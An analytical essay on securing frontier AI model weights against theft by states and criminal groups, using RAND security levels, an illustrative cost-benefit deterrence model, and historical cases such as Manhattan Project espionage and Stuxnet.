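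Google and OpenAI had promised less when Nevo wrote his proposal, though their policies may have changed since. He says that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security have since contributed to the SL5 standard, but this doesn't commit either company to adopting it.

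Current security is probably well below SL4. The forum post puts most laboratories at SL2 or SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, although she expected this to become less common. This practice would not meet even RAND's SL2, which requires a laboratory to store weights only on servers.

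Intruders have also reached information that could help them plan a theft. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of how the company designed its AI. Staff messages can reveal who has access to the weights, which tools they use and what they complain about. If a laboratory isolates its weights but protects its messages poorly, a state can more easily choose whom to recruit.

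## Which attackers stronger defence would deter

Better security will deter some attackers but not others. Sytsma's economic framework, which RAND published in August 2026, helps explain which ones. It covers the spread of dangerous AI capabilities in general, and its main examples of controls are export restrictions and rules on access to cloud computing.

In the framework, each actor compares a capability's value with the cost of acquiring it. Once a developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, including some that governments don't trust with it. Policing them all may eventually take more effort than governments can sustain.

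Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reproduce, and the cost falls fourfold a year, the rate Ord estimates for training. An actor that values the capability at $30 million will find it worth acquiring after about ten months. If export controls double the cost, that actor has to wait another six months, while an actor that values the capability at $500 million will pay either price immediately. Controls therefore delay actors near the margin. Even a tenfold increase in cost would delay them by only about 20 months.

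The idea of a margin applies to theft too, but here falling costs have the opposite effect on demand. As a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce, stealing it becomes less attractive, because V includes only the value the weights add beyond the next-best route. Fewer attackers should therefore want a particular set of weights over time. An attacker can also pay for an operation and get nothing, so the decision depends on the odds of success as well as the cost.

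Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Protecting weights is a good example, since a secure data centre costs about the same whether five states or 50 want to steal the weights. But more attackers still mean more risk. If 50 attackers each have an independent 1% chance of success, there is about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds.

### Three attackers and three levels of security

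The next two tables apply the decision rule to a top-tier state with plenty of computing power, a capable state with little, and a criminal group. The capable state can mount OC4 operations but not OC5 ones. All the inputs are illustrative assumptions.

| Attacker | V | C | B | a | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier state | $10 billion | $20 million at SL3, $600 million at SL4, $1 billion at SL5 | $300 million | 50% | $2 billion |
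| Capable state | $1 billion | $50 million | $50 million | 50% | $500 million |
| Criminal group | $50 million | $5 million | $1 million | 20% | $20 million |

The chance of detection, d, is 30% at SL3, 50% at SL4 and 70% at SL5 for every attacker. An operation has a 50% chance of success against security one level below its own, 10% against the matching level, and a tenth of the previous figure for each level above that. The exception is an OC5 operation against SL5, which has a 15% chance, the middle of the range that SL5's supporters hope for. The top-tier state needs only an OC4 operation at SL3, but mounts an OC5 operation at SL4 and SL5.

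For the capable state, V is close to the earlier valuation of a withheld cyber model, which a state can use with few chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a determined state can always build last year's model. The newest models are harder to build, since a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion. Theft would put such a state about a year ahead of what it could build itself.

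Each cell in the results gives the chance of success, then the break-even chance.

| Attacker | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier state | 50%, 4.1%: attempts | 50%, 12.5%: attempts | 15%, 19.1%: abstains |
| Capable state | 50%, 14%: attempts | 10%, 20%: abstains | 1%, 26%: abstains |
| Criminal group | 10%, 13%: abstains | 1%, 15%: abstains | 0.1%, 17%: abstains |

If V is ten times higher, one result changes for each attacker. The top-tier state now attempts the theft at SL5, the capable state at SL4 and the criminal group at SL3. RAND designed each of these levels to stop the attacker that now attempts the theft there. If V is ten times lower, the top-tier state gives up at SL4 but still attempts the theft at SL3, and the other two never attempt it.

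Four of the nine results stay the same across this hundredfold range. The top-tier state always attempts the theft at SL3, the capable state never does at SL5, and the criminal group never does at SL4 or SL5.

The most important result in the table, that SL5 deters a top-tier state, is also one of the weakest. If the state's chance of success were 20% instead of 15%, which is still within the range SL5's supporters hope for, it would go ahead, because its expected gain would be $2 billion against an expected cost of $1.91 billion. It would also go ahead at 15% if it expected to learn enough from a failure to have a 25% chance on a second try, because the two attempts together would then have an expected net gain of about $90 million.

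Anthropic's ASL-3 standard sets a similar limit on which attackers it covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the standard's list, which includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack broadly without tailoring their methods to a target. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against states that set out to steal the weights.

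### Shared weights and better tools

A state that SL4 deters from stealing the weights may still get them from a stronger state. The top-tier state in the table has a 50% chance of stealing them at SL4. If there is a 20% chance that it would then share them with the weaker state, the weaker state has a 10% chance of getting them this way, the same chance it would have if it tried to steal them itself.

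A state that has just spent $600 million stealing weights has good reasons not to share them, because sharing would reduce its advantage and increase the chance that somebody discovers the theft. It could instead run the model on its own computers and let an ally use it there, which would give the ally much of the benefit without a copy. But a government might still hand over weights that are about to lose their value, or sell them to a country that is already hostile to its rival.

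The worst outcome for the laboratory would be for the thief to publish the weights. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. Criminals who could never have broken into the laboratory would then have the weights for free. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people using stolen weights wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to deploy models safely. A laboratory may therefore need security that can stop the most capable attacker to keep the weights from less capable ones.

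AI tools could also make weak attackers stronger. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) writes that in a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. In June, CNAS (2026) had warned that Chinese models with the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos or GPT-5.5 would make intrusions faster, easier to scale and harder to detect.

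Small improvements of this kind would change some of the results. If AI cut the criminal group's costs from $5 million to $1 million, its break-even chance at SL3 would fall from 13% to 5%, so it would attempt the theft at a 10% chance of success. If AI cut the capable state's chance of being detected at SL4 from 50% to 10%, its break-even chance would fall from 20% to 8%, and it would also attempt the theft.

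Better hacking tools don't help attackers recruit an employee or carry a drive out of a guarded building, so AI probably weakens SL3 more than SL5. A laboratory that meets SL3 today should check each year whether criminals can do what only intelligence agencies could do before.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is one test of how well strong security works against different attackers. Its security staff read mail, listened to telephone calls and kept the most sensitive work at remote guarded sites. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, no German or Japanese spy penetrated the project. Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but the authorities quickly caught most of its agents.

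Soviet intelligence had more success, though not at first. In 1943 security officials learned that Soviet agents were approaching physicists at Berkeley. They put the scientists under surveillance and had some drafted so that the army could move them to other work. In 1944 the Manhattan Project dismissed several employees in Chicago whom the FBI suspected of passing on secrets. These failures evidently didn't deter Soviet intelligence, which kept trying.

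The Soviet Union already had a large spy network and many sympathisers in the United States and Britain. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, had volunteered to spy in 1941. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, also volunteered. Most of the spies acted out of conviction rather than for money. The Soviet Union spent heavily on espionage in both countries, but each additional source inside the project probably cost it little. One of the few prices on record is an offer to pay university tuition for David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, so that he could return to atomic research, but the university rejected him.

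The agents took most of the personal risk. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg and sentenced David Greenglass to 15 years in prison, but only after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

OSTI estimates that espionage brought the first Soviet atomic bomb test forward by at least 12 to 18 months. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report to the US Congress by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, put the gain at 18 months or more. The United States had built three plants that used different methods to produce uranium for bombs, and one proved far better. Fuchs knew that method in detail, so the Soviet Union could avoid some expensive mistakes.

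In *Why spy?* (2015), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, is more cautious about the time saved. He writes that Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the stolen information and repeated all the work themselves, and that most of the effort in building a bomb goes into producing the material for it. The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one. If the official estimates are right, it would have come about a year to a year and a half later without espionage.

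The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, mainly because Soviet intelligence had better access to people who worked there. OSTI concludes that the United States probably couldn't have prevented the Soviet spying. However, the spies took designs and know-how, which resemble algorithmic insights more than weights, so limits on copying should protect weights better than they protected the bomb.

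### Stuxnet

Stuxnet shows that a top-tier state can breach an isolated network. The software, which most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so somebody had to carry the software inside.

Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* relays a Dutch newspaper's account that Erik van Sabben, an engineer working for Dutch intelligence, installed the malware, probably hidden in a water pump. Graham Cluley's *Stuxnet* finds an undercover engineer more plausible than the popular story of a USB stick left in a car park for someone to pick up.

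The newspaper reported that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to develop. If that figure is right, the operation reached RAND's spending ceiling for OC5. The engineer also risked his life, and the two governments risked exposing their tools, which researchers found in 2010.

*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier on Security, 2013) quotes an estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, because the attackers wanted the damage to look like unreliable equipment. The risk of discovery can therefore raise an attacker's costs even if the defender never notices anything. Hiding the theft of weights may be easier, since copying them doesn't break any machines.

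Sources disagree about how much Stuxnet achieved. Dark Reading repeats a claim that it set Iran's programme back by several years. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, says it disabled nearly 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz without crippling Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Losing about a ninth of the machines seems too little to explain a delay of several years. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* judges that Stuxnet failed if its goal was to destroy all the centrifuges, but may have succeeded for a while if the goal was a limited setback.

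Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* suggests that an attack can also be valuable as an experiment. The Stuxnet attackers moved from a complex early version to a simpler one and took less care to hide it. Langner argues that by then they had begun to treat the campaign as the first field experiment with a new kind of weapon. An outsider who counted only broken centrifuges would have underestimated V.

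Lindsay, a researcher in international security, argues that Stuxnet's complexity shows that cyberattacks are harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally assume. He also argues that cyber weapons slightly favour strong states over weak ones, which fits the table, where stronger security deters the capable state before the top-tier one.

The Stuxnet attackers only had to get a small program into the plant, while someone stealing model weights has to get terabytes out of a laboratory. A trusted engineer with a reason to visit could help with either.

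### What the record leaves out

When strong security deters a theft, or the defender quietly stops one, there is little or no public record. The famous cases are therefore better evidence of when security fails than of how often it does. During the Second World War, American officials were reluctant to arrest Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the Manhattan Project, and Arthur Adams, a Soviet intelligence officer, because arrests might have drawn attention to the bomb, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023).

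Successful spies also stay hidden. The public learned about Hall only in the mid-1990s, and historians confirmed a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (Carr and McGehee, 2021, *The fourth atomic spy*).

Suppose 100 states consider an operation: 70 decide against it, 20 try and fail, and ten succeed. If half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures become public, the public record will contain five successes and two failures, a success rate of 71%. In fact, only 33% of the attempts succeeded, and only 10% of the states that considered an operation carried one out successfully. If instead a tenth of the successes and half of the failures become public, the record will contain one success and ten failures, a success rate of 9%. Nobody can correct the record without knowing whether successes or failures are better hidden.

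The 70 states that decided against the operation are missing in both versions. Archives might eventually reveal some of those decisions, but an agency may never write down that it dropped an idea because the target looked too difficult. The historical cases are evidence that strong defences have failed to deter states, but they can't be used to work out how often such defences have succeeded.

The atomic bomb was among the most valuable secrets of its century, and Iran's enrichment programme was a top priority for the governments trying to stop it. States that took large risks over these targets might not take them to steal a model that open-weight competitors will match in six months.

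### Whether to aim for cost, low odds or delay

The best argument that cost can't deter a top-tier state is that the cost would have to rise so much. In the base case, it had to rise to more than four times RAND's ceiling for an OC5 operation. The Soviet Union and the attackers behind Stuxnet both accepted large costs for targets they considered vital. The argument is weaker for a publicly sold model, because its weights may be worth so little that ordinary costs are enough to deter theft.

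The arithmetic supports those who think low odds can deter such a state. If the top-tier state in the table has only a 10% chance of success at SL5, any operation that costs more than $90 million is not worth attempting. Its operation costs $1 billion, which is more than enough to deter it at those odds but would be far too little at 50%. But the state has to believe the odds are that low, and it may break in to find out. If V is $100 billion, the chance of success also has to be below 1.9% to deter it, and no one has shown that a working laboratory can achieve that.

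Stronger security can prevent thefts even when it doesn't deter a state from trying. Suppose a state tries to steal ten successive models whatever the odds. If security cuts its chance of success each time from 50% to 15%, it will steal 1.5 models on average instead of five.

Wellerstein attributes a similar view to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. On this account, secrecy was meant to make other countries spend more time and resources on getting the bomb, which might also discourage some of them. It was never meant to deny them the bomb for good. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* makes the same distinction about Western export controls during the Cold War, which delayed adversaries' technological development without stopping them from acquiring the technology.

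How long a laboratory can delay a thief depends on the thief's other options. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the time until an actor gets an adequate substitute for a restricted model. Each route, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release, has its own yearly rate, and the average wait is one divided by the sum of these rates. For sophisticated adversaries, Commey assumes a baseline total of 0.95 a year, which gives an average wait of about 1.05 years.

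If theft accounts for a quarter of that rate, stopping all theft lengthens the wait to 1.4 years, about four months longer. If theft accounts for three-quarters, the wait becomes 4.2 years. Weight security therefore adds the most delay when the attacker has no good alternative to theft, which is also when V is highest and deterrence is hardest.

Delaying an attacker is useful only if someone uses the time. Sytsma recommends using it to set up safeguards against the harms themselves, such as controls on the other things an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into a weapon. In Commey's model, defenders who receive an AI model early and take six months on average to put it to use have a 68% chance of finishing before the adversary gets a substitute. Stopping theft raises that chance to 74% if theft accounted for a quarter of the adversary's rate of getting a substitute, or to 89% if it accounted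 for three-quarters.

A government could accept occasional thefts of models that lose their value within months. It would be much less able to accept the theft of an internal model that speeds up AI research, because one theft could help a rival build every model that follows. If an attempt to steal such a model had a 15% chance of success, that might be low enough to deter the thief but still too high for the government to accept.
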